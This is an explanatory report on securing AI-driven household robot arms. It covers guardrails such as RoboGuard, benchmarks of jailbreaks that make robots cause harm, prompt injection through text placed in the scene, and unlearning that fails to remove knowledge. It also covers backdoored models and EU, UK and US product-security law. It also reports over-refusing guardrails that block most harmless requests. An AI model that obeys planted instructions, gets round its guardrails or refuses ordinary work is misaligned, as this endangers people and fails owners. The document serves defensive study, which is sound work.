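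A separate processor is still vulnerable if an intruder can reach it over a network. In 2017, attackers used malware now known as Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were there only to shut down equipment before a dangerous fault. The attackers reached them through an engineering computer on the same network, and staff had left the physical key on the controllers in the position that permits reprogramming. According to FireEye, a security company that investigated, some of the controllers detected an error during the attack and shut the plant down, which exposed the intrusion. If the attackers had succeeded, they could have disabled the protection and then caused an accident. The kitchen arm's safety controller should therefore have no network connection, or at least refuse new settings unless somebody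 presses a switch on the arm.

Even a perfectly isolated controller can't stop harm done within the limits it enforces. An arm can gently hold a letter up to the camera, slowly turn a gas tap, or cut a hand with a knife at a normal speed for slicing an apple. *SafeStage* (2026) suggests that limits on speed and distance miss a lot even when nobody is attacking. It tested four robot models and found that 70.84% of the runs that completed their task were unsafe. For example, a robot might move an object without first dealing with whatever was stacked on it, or leave things in an unstable position. Adding a general safety reminder to the prompt reduced the share of unsafe runs only to 69.98%.

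An attacker may also want the arm to stop. Liu and colleagues list research on "semantic denial of service", in which words that sound like a safety problem make a robot halt repeatedly. Stopping isn't always safe for an arm holding a pan of hot oil or a humanoid that has to keep its balance.

### RoboGuard

To prevent harm that is gentle and slow, a check has to take account of what the action means. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a plan checker called RoboGuard, which works in four steps:

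1. Before the robot goes into use, its designer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone, and describes what the robot can do.
2. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of places and objects.
3. A language model reads the rules and the map and turns them into exact constraints for this particular place.
4. An ordinary program compares the planner's proposal with the constraints. If the plan breaks one, the program replaces it with behaviour that satisfies them all.

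The constraints are in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. For example,

$$\Box\, \neg\, \text{goto}(\text{region 3})$$

means that the robot must never go to region 3. Every rule $i$ produces a constraint $\phi^{(i)}$, and the plan has to satisfy all of them together:

$$\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}$$

The language model in step 3 never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak addressed to the planner doesn't reach it. In one trial, somebody asked the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, and RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept the robot away from them.

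In simulation, RoboPAIR, the automated jailbreak, got the planner to produce harmful behaviour in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and in 2.3% with it. The rate was 5.2% when the attacking model had access to the map and RoboGuard's constraints and could adapt its requests to them. In tests of 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's success rate from 100% to 0%. The robot still completed all ten harmless tasks, though ten is a small sample for estimating the false alarm rate.

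Ravichandran and colleagues prove that step 4 always returns a plan that satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$. But a language model writes $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, and the proof doesn't show that $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ covers every danger. Some failures involved objects such as a hammer, which is a tool but also a possible weapon. In the office-building tests, telling the language model to answer without reasoning step by step raised the attacker's success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also relies on an accurate map. If an intruder removes a person from the map, the constraint that protects that person disappears too.

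### How plan checkers did in an independent test

A method usually does best in its inventors' own tests. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared RoboGuard and five other guardrails on the same simulated household robot, using 300 harmful instructions, disguised with five kinds of jailbreak, and 300 harmless ones.

Before each action, the guardrail AgentSpec applies fixed rules, and the guardrail RoboSafe has a language model apply safety rules. The guardrails Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are classifiers, models trained to label requests or plans as safe or unsafe. The results below are for a robot whose planner was GPT-4o, and the two classifiers received only text.

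| Guardrail | Attacks that ended in harm | Harmless requests blocked | Time spent checking each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | None | None |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 3.4% | Almost none |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, before planning | 20.1% | 2.7% | Under a second |
| EMBGuard, after planning | 19.6% | 31.1% | Under a second |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 91.0% | 22.8 seconds |

RoboSafe hardly distinguished attacks from harmless requests on this test. It looks best because it let through only 7.2% of the attacks, but it also let through only 9.0% of the harmless requests. Turning the robot off would have been slightly better at preventing harm.

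RoboGuard took 7.6 seconds per task, and 23.9% of attacks still ended in harm, ten times the rate for RoboPAIR attacks in the simulation run by RoboGuard's inventors. The two tests used different tasks, and the inventors mostly worked with a robot that drove around inspecting things, whereas the household robot had 17 skills and could cause fires, electric shocks or poisoning. RoboGuard's three general rules probably cover the dangers of driving somewhere better than the dangers of working in a kitchen.

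Showing the classifiers what the robot saw didn't help either. With the camera image added, Llama Guard failed to intervene after planning in 66.1% of attacks, up from 44.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects makes a dangerous request look harmless, but they don't test this explanation.

The attackers in this comparison optimised their requests to mislead the planner, not the guardrail, so someone who knew which guardrail the arm used might do better. The planner models were also old by October 2026. The false alarms, though, need no attacker, and an owner would meet them every day. The chance that an alarm is about a real attack is

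$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

where $p$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $D$ is the share of attacks that set off the alarm, and $F$ is the share of harmless requests that do. Llama Guard, the best compromise in the table, has a $D$ of 60% and an $F$ of 2.7%. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 450 would be real. An owner who made twenty requests a day would see a false alarm roughly every other day, and might well switch the guardrail off.

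### Checks that run while the arm moves

A VLA like the kitchen arm's may produce no plan to check, so a monitor has to check its movements instead. *ActFovea* (2026) compares what the camera shows with what the arm's recent actions and joint positions should have produced. If the picture is out of date or the movement doesn't match, it tries to correct the input and checks the resulting actions before accepting them. This raised the success rate by 7.0 percentage points when the actions drifted and by 9.8 when the images arrived late. But it was built for disturbances. If an intruder changed the owner's request, the images and movements would still match, so this comparison wouldn't reveal the change.

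*LabGuard* (2026) turns existing written laboratory rules into monitors that a computer can run. In simulation, these monitors intervened at most 0.5% of the time and didn't reduce task success. They intervened far less often than RoboSafe, though a laboratory with written procedures is more predictable than a kitchen, and the safety software itself counted most of the violations.

Safety checks that depend on meaning are slow. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a learned filter that accepts a limit in ordinary words and, like Simplex, can switch to a safer controller. It needs about 43 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 milliseconds available to a robot that acts 20 times a second. A second mode, which stays closer to the original action, takes more than four times that limit. The delay didn't affect the tests because the simulator waited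 for the filter, but outside a simulator, objects keep falling and people keep approaching while the filter runs.

Liu and colleagues recommend combining fast and slow checks. Geometric limits would apply at every step, and a large model would review the meaning of the actions less often, or when something looked unusual. This would suit an arm that works in chunks of fifty actions, because a monitor could examine a whole chunk before the arm starts it.

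An alarm is useful only if responding to it improves the outcome. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore resets the robot and its model to their state when the alarm went off, and compares the resources needed to complete the task after different responses. A monitor might predict failures correctly but always too late for any response to help, and scoring only its predictions would not reveal this.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

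A guardrail that looks for harmful content can miss a politely worded instruction on a card left on the worktop, because the wording is harmless and the problem is that the instruction comes from a source with no authority over the robot arm. Liu and colleagues argue that every piece of information should carry a record of where it came from and what it may influence. The arm's controller could then use text in the room to interpret the scene, but that text could not change the owner's goal.

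One way to write this as a rule is to give each source $i$ a level of authority $\text{auth}(i)$, and each action $a$ a level it requires, $\text{req}(a)$. The arm may do $a$ only if

$$\min_{i \in I(a)} \text{auth}(i) \geq \text{req}(a)$$

where $I(a)$ is the set of everything that influenced the choice of $a$. For a single VLA this rule is useless. All its inputs go into one calculation, so the card influences every action, and the arm would either do nothing or obey anybody.

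The maker therefore has to split the work. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system that does this for software assistants. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a small program. A second model reads the untrusted material, but it can only fill in values the program calls for and can't add steps. The system completed 77% of a standard set of office-type tasks with this protection and 84% without it.

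For the arm, the planner would receive "put the scissors in the drawer" and write the steps. The second model would use an image of the worktop to return two positions, one for the scissors and one for the drawer. The card could perhaps still cause it to return the position of a medicine bottle, so that the arm put the wrong thing in the drawer, but the card couldn't start a new task. This design also makes it harder for the arm to follow instructions in the scene that the owner does want followed, such as a recipe taped to the wall.

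Researchers have tried parts of this on robots. RoboGuard keeps the user's words away from the model that writes the constraints, and it worked on a real wheeled robot. Liu and colleagues list another real-robot study, which defended against misleading signs by hardening the prompt, checking decisions in two stages and masking any text in the image. Masking also hides useful text, such as the warning on the bleach. For groups of robots, Liu and colleagues list systems that keep each robot's model in a separate context or verify information from other robots, both tested only in simulation. Apparently no one has published a test, on a robot driven by a VLA, of a complete separation like the one for software assistants.

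### A model that can do only its job

The most direct defense against re-tasking is to remove the general abilities that other tasks would require. Robot training often weakens these abilities by accident, and a maker could try to remove them deliberately and thoroughly.

The most reliable way to limit what a captured controller can do is to build it without abilities its job doesn't need. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao et al., 2023) describes ACT, a small model trained separately for each task. With about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, it learned jobs such as inserting a battery and succeeded 80–90% of the time. ACT takes camera images and joint positions and outputs movements. It has no language input, so a visitor can't give it a new task in words, and an intruder who copied it couldn't use it to summarise letters.

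Distillation is a compromise. The maker runs a large general model on examples of the job and trains a small one to imitate its outputs:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{job}}\left[\,\ell\big(S_\theta(x),\, T(x)\big)\right]$$

$T$ is the large model, $S_\theta$ is the small one, and $\ell$ measures the difference between their outputs. If the small model starts from random weights, it learns only from the examples, but if it starts from the weights of a general model, it may retain that model's other abilities in hidden form.

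Abilities are hard to remove once a model has them. "Unlearning" methods train a model to fail on a chosen subject while keeping its other skills. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested such methods in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained the altered models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then asked about others. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information had stayed in the weights.

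Two studies from 2025 had better results, and both kept the unwanted knowledge out of the final weights from the start. Lee, Foote and colleagues, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that a student model with random initial weights could copy the behaviour of an altered model without inheriting its hidden abilities. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about biological threats out of the training data. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, but could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

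None of these experiments involved a robot, and removing one subject is easier than removing a general skill. A maker can filter out virology, but a model without the ability to read couldn't understand written requests. Liu and colleagues list one study of unlearning in VLAs, VLA-Forget, which its developers tested in simulation.

A narrow model also copes less well with the unexpected. The arm that Hancock and colleagues tested with an unfamiliar cartoon character did twice as well when it could use its general knowledge. In a kitchen, a model trained on scissors and cutlery may treat a hearing aid as rubbish, and it can't understand an owner who shouts that it is holding her medicine. Makers are moving towards general models for good commercial reasons, and a separate ACT-style model for every chore would quickly become impractical.

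A model that can't read is close to a complete defence against a visitor who shows it a card with written instructions. It does little against an intruder with root access, who can send the camera images to a capable model elsewhere and command the motors directly. A maker could get part of the benefit more cheaply by keeping the general model but letting the phone app send only the number of a chore from a fixed list.

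### Where researchers have put their effort

Liu and colleagues compared their 58 records of attacks with 61 records of defences. Many records cover several places, so the columns add up to more than 58 and 61.

| Place | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Interface between model and controls | 29 | 46 |
| Camera and microphone signals | 29 | 20 |
| Plans and goals | 17 | 22 |
| Supply of the model and its data | 16 | 12 |
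| Requests from users | 15 | 8 |
| The model's reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Text and objects in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| Middleware, network and cloud | 6 | 2 |
| Execution control | 5 | 18 |
| Record of the robot's state and surroundings | 4 | 8 |
| Messages between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Memory and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |

Three quarters of the defences cover the point where the model's output becomes an action. This makes engineering sense because a filter there can work with any model, however the attacker got in. But it checks only whether an action looks dangerous at that moment. It won't detect a false instruction planted in the arm's memory a week earlier, and it can't help when the action looks harmless.

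Many of these defences also rely on the robot's own information about its surroundings. RoboGuard needs a correct map, and VLPSA needs correct obstacle positions. Only four attack records directly involve forging that information, so there is little evidence of how well such defences work when it is false.

The counts are a poor measure of danger, partly because researchers study what is convenient. Anyone with a graphics card can download a VLA and test a patch in simulation, while testing a maker's cloud service requires a product and often permission. The survey also left out most conventional robot security research, keeping only work closely connected to robots with general models. The cloud faults that exposed the DJI and Shark vacuums belong in the row for middleware, network and cloud, where Liu and colleagues found two defences.

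## What laws and standards require of makers

Many of the checks missing from devices that were taken over would have cost little, but makers such as SharkNinja and Unitree added them only after outsiders found the flaws.

### Why makers spend too little on security

A buyer can compare two robot arms by price, reach and looks, but can't tell in a shop whether the maker's cloud checks who owns which arm. The economist George Akerlof described the result for used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). If buyers can't recognise quality, they won't pay extra for it, so sellers who provide it lose money. Ross Anderson applied the argument to software in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001).

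Much of the harm also falls on people who neither made nor bought the device. When a botnet uses a television box to attack a website, the website's owner suffers and the box's owner may notice nothing. Suppose a security measure costs $c$ per device and lowers the chance of a takeover by $\Delta p$. If a takeover costs the maker $L_M$, the owner $L_O$ and everyone else $L_V$, the measure is worthwhile for society when

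$$c < \Delta p\,(L_M + L_O + L_V)$$

but it pays for the maker only when $c < \Delta p\, L_M$. With invented figures, a measure that costs €2 and lowers the chance by one percentage point might prevent a loss of €50 to the maker, €400 to the owner and €150 to others. Society saves €6 per device on average and the maker saves 50 cents, so the maker leaves the measure out.

This problem gets worse as a product ages. The maker is paid once but has to keep engineers working on the product for as long as people use it, while ending updates may lead an owner to buy a new arm.

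### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) responds to these problems. Its opening recitals blame widespread vulnerabilities, inconsistent updates and buyers who lack the information to choose a secure product. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, wherever the maker is based. Cars are an exception because they have their own cybersecurity rules. It takes effect in stages, alongside several other laws:

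| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2024 | The United Kingdom's security rules for consumer devices |
| 1 August 2025 | The EU's security rules for radio equipment |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The EU's Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | The main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The EU's requirements for high-risk AI in products, including machinery |

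From December 2027, a maker has to assess the security risks of each product and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The product must have secure default settings, control who has access, and protect commands and programs from tampering. Security updates must be free and, where applicable, install automatically unless the owner opts out. The maker can choose which techniques to use to meet these requirements.

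The maker's own cloud counts as part of the product if the product needs it for one of its functions. The faulty permissions behind the DJI and Shark takeovers would therefore fall under the act. A cloud planner that another company designs and runs probably would not, so the act may cover only the smaller model in an arm whose AI is split between two companies.

The maker has to fix vulnerabilities for as long as people are likely to use the product, and for at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. An arm likely to last eight years should get about eight years of fixes, and each update must stay available for at least ten years after its release. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. But a maker that goes out of business only has to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers, and nobody has to take over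 the updates.

### When a maker has to report an attack

Since September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a remedy becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notification. Makers must also tell affected users.

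The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. Tokay0 took over only vacuums he had bought, so his research would not have met that test. The category of severe incidents is broader and includes events that could harm a product's ability to protect sensitive data. One customer's access to thousands of other people's DJI vacuums might well qualify, although he meant no harm. A maker cannot report an intruder who secretly watches through a camera until it discovers the intrusion.

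The reporting duty covers products sold before December 2027, but the duty to fix products applies to these only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. If criminals take over kitchen arms sold in 2026, the maker must warn the authorities within a day, but the act does not require it to repair the arms.

### Radio equipment, machinery and AI

The EU's rules for radio equipment already apply to new arms with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A 2022 regulation requires internet-connected radio equipment not to harm networks, and equipment that handles personal data to protect that data. Makers usually show compliance by following the EN 18031 standards. With narrow exceptions, these standards require secret keys installed at the factory to be different on each device, which makes them the most direct European rule against a shared key like UniPwn's.

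The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is more concerned with injury. Under its requirement headed "Protection against corruption", connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and the maker must protect safety-critical software against accidental or deliberate changes. The machine must also record interventions in that software. These requirements address the kind of attack that Triton's operators attempted on safety controllers. But the regulation leaves out household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, so it probably doesn't cover a robot arm sold for kitchens, though it covers the same arm in a workshop.

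Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to dealing with the takeover of a device's AI for other purposes. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised people to "alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, makers must also take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and say their legal terms are hard to match to machine-learning research.

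Article 15 may not apply directly to either arm because of amendments the European Union adopted in 2026. Under the amendments, Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent rules to the Machinery Regulation. Those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. The kitchen arm remains under product laws to which Article 15 can apply, but its AI would be high-risk only if the arm needed an outside safety assessment. The amendments exclude assessments required only for other reasons, such as radio interference. Many household products need no outside assessment, so the kitchen arm's model would probably not be high-risk.

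Where Article 15 does apply, a product can satisfy the article's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, provided the maker's declaration shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A maker that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

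### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has far fewer requirements. A maker of consumer devices must give each device its own password or let the user set one, publish a way to report flaws, and state the minimum period for which it will provide security updates, though the Act doesn't set how long that period must be. The password rule would have blocked Mirai's main method, but it probably would not have covered UniPwn, where the secret was an encryption key.

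The United States relies more on voluntary measures. In March 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the Cyber Trust Mark, a security label for consumer devices. An executive order of June 2025 directed agencies to prepare purchasing rules that would require the label on consumer devices sold to the federal government from 4 January 2027. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the programme, withdrew in December 2025 after the FCC began examining the company's ties to China. But a California law has required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020, and it treats a unique factory password as one way to provide them.

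Federal rules on foreign products have gone further. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted connected cars that contain certain Chinese or Russian technology, starting with software in model year 2027. In December 2025 the FCC largely stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones. Neither measure targets robot arms. A product's origin is also a poor guide to the faults found in household robots, since the cloud services of SharkNinja, an American company, and DJI, a Chinese one, had much the same fault.

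### Standards for industrial robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements. They apply only where an attack could affect the robot's safety. For example, a maker or installer has to consider whether someone could change a speed limit over the network, but has to consider theft of the camera images only if it could create a danger. The standard does not cover consumer products such as the kitchen arm.

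IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, is broader. Part 4-1 covers how a maker develops its products, including how it tests them, handles reported flaws and issues updates. Part 4-2 sets technical requirements for components in seven areas:

- identifying and authenticating users and devices
- controlling what they may do
- protecting the integrity of the system
- keeping data confidential
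- restricting the flow of data
- responding to security events
- keeping the system available

The requirements increase over four security levels, from the first, meant to stop accidental misuse, to the fourth, meant to stop skilled attackers with extensive resources. A buyer therefore learns little from a label that mentions IEC 62443 without giving the level. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, though factories often write such standards into contracts.

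### The rules applied to the robot arm

| Rule | Forbids one key shared by all arms | Requires fixes after sale | Requires a report of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not by name, but a published key would be a known vulnerability | Yes, for arms sold from December 2027 | Yes, including attacks on older arms |
| EU radio rules | Usually, through EN 18031 | No set support period | No |
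| Machinery Regulation, workshop arm only | Only if the key could lead to danger | No set support period | No, but the arm must record tampering with safety software |
| UK act, consumer arm only | No, only shared passwords | No, but the maker must state the update period | No |
| Cyber Trust Mark | Voluntary | Voluntary | No |
| IEC 62443 | At higher levels, which require unique device identities | Requires a process for issuing them | Not to a public authority |

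The Cyber Resilience Act has the widest reach, but some of its terms are vague. Makers must fix vulnerabilities "without delay", but the act doesn't set a number of days, so it's unclear how long they may take. A regulator would probably consider SharkNinja's four and a half months too long.

### Abilities that no rule limits

None of these rules limits the arm's model to the abilities its job requires. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to limit "attack surfaces", such as open network services, and to collect no more data than the product needs, but it sets no similar limit on abilities. An arm sold for putting away cutlery could contain a model that can also write programs and read letters, and it would comply fully if access to the model was secure. The required risk assessment has to consider foreseeable use, so it could cover the extra abilities, but makers don't have to remove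 them.

The AI Act does place duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including a duty to protect the models themselves. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a robot model with 3 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need

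$$6 \times (3 \times 10^9) \times 10^{13} = 1.8 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, less than a fiftieth of the threshold. A cloud planner might exceed it, but a model that fits on the arm almost certainly would not.

The rules also only partly cover backdoors in downloaded models. Makers must exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free ones, but no known test can rule out a hidden trigger. Someone who publishes a poisoned model free of charge may have no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, although planting a backdoor could be a crime under other laws.

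### Objections about cost and scope

In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation and other open-source organisations warned in an open letter that the draft Cyber Resilience Act could make people who give software away responsible for how companies use it. Legislators then changed the text considerably. The final act doesn't apply to individuals who contribute code to other people's projects, or to free software that its developers don't monetise. Foundations that support free software for commercial use have lighter duties and can't be fined. The foundation behind ROS 2 would probably be in this group.

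The boundary between commercial and non-commercial software is still unclear for robot models. The act treats software as commercial if its maker uses it to earn money from other services, but excludes free components that their maker doesn't monetise. NVIDIA gives away the weights of GR00T and sells the computers that run it, so a lawyer could argue either that GR00T is commercial or that it is excluded.

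Manufacturers complained about cost and time. In November 2023 Siemens, Ericsson, Schneider Electric and others warned that a shortage of assessors could delay products and disrupt supply chains. The final act gave manufacturers three years to prepare for the main duties, instead of the two originally proposed, and lets the makers of most products assess compliance themselves. The Commission had estimated that compliance would cost about €29 billion and that fewer incidents would save €180–290 billion a year. But it was assessing its own proposal, and the savings depend on how many attacks the rules prevent, which nobody can yet measure. The act doesn't exempt small companies, but the smallest can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

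Machinery makers objected to having to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and the 2026 amendments largely resolved their objection. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, explains that a maker should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission now has to write machinery rules that give the same protection, and whether the change weakens security will depend on those rules.

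### Enforcement

National market surveillance authorities enforce the Cyber Resilience Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*. A maker that fails to report an attack faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*. British regulators can impose fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In December 2026, the European reporting duty had applied for about three months, and authorities could not yet penalise anyone for breaching the main duties.

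Regulators have used older laws against insecure devices. In 2017 Germany's Federal Network Agency banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that let anyone within Bluetooth range listen through its microphone. The agency treated it as an illegal hidden listening device and told parents to destroy it. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's camera company, of letting employees watch customers' private videos and of neglecting basic protections against hackers, some of whom had used the cameras to harass people in their homes. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million.
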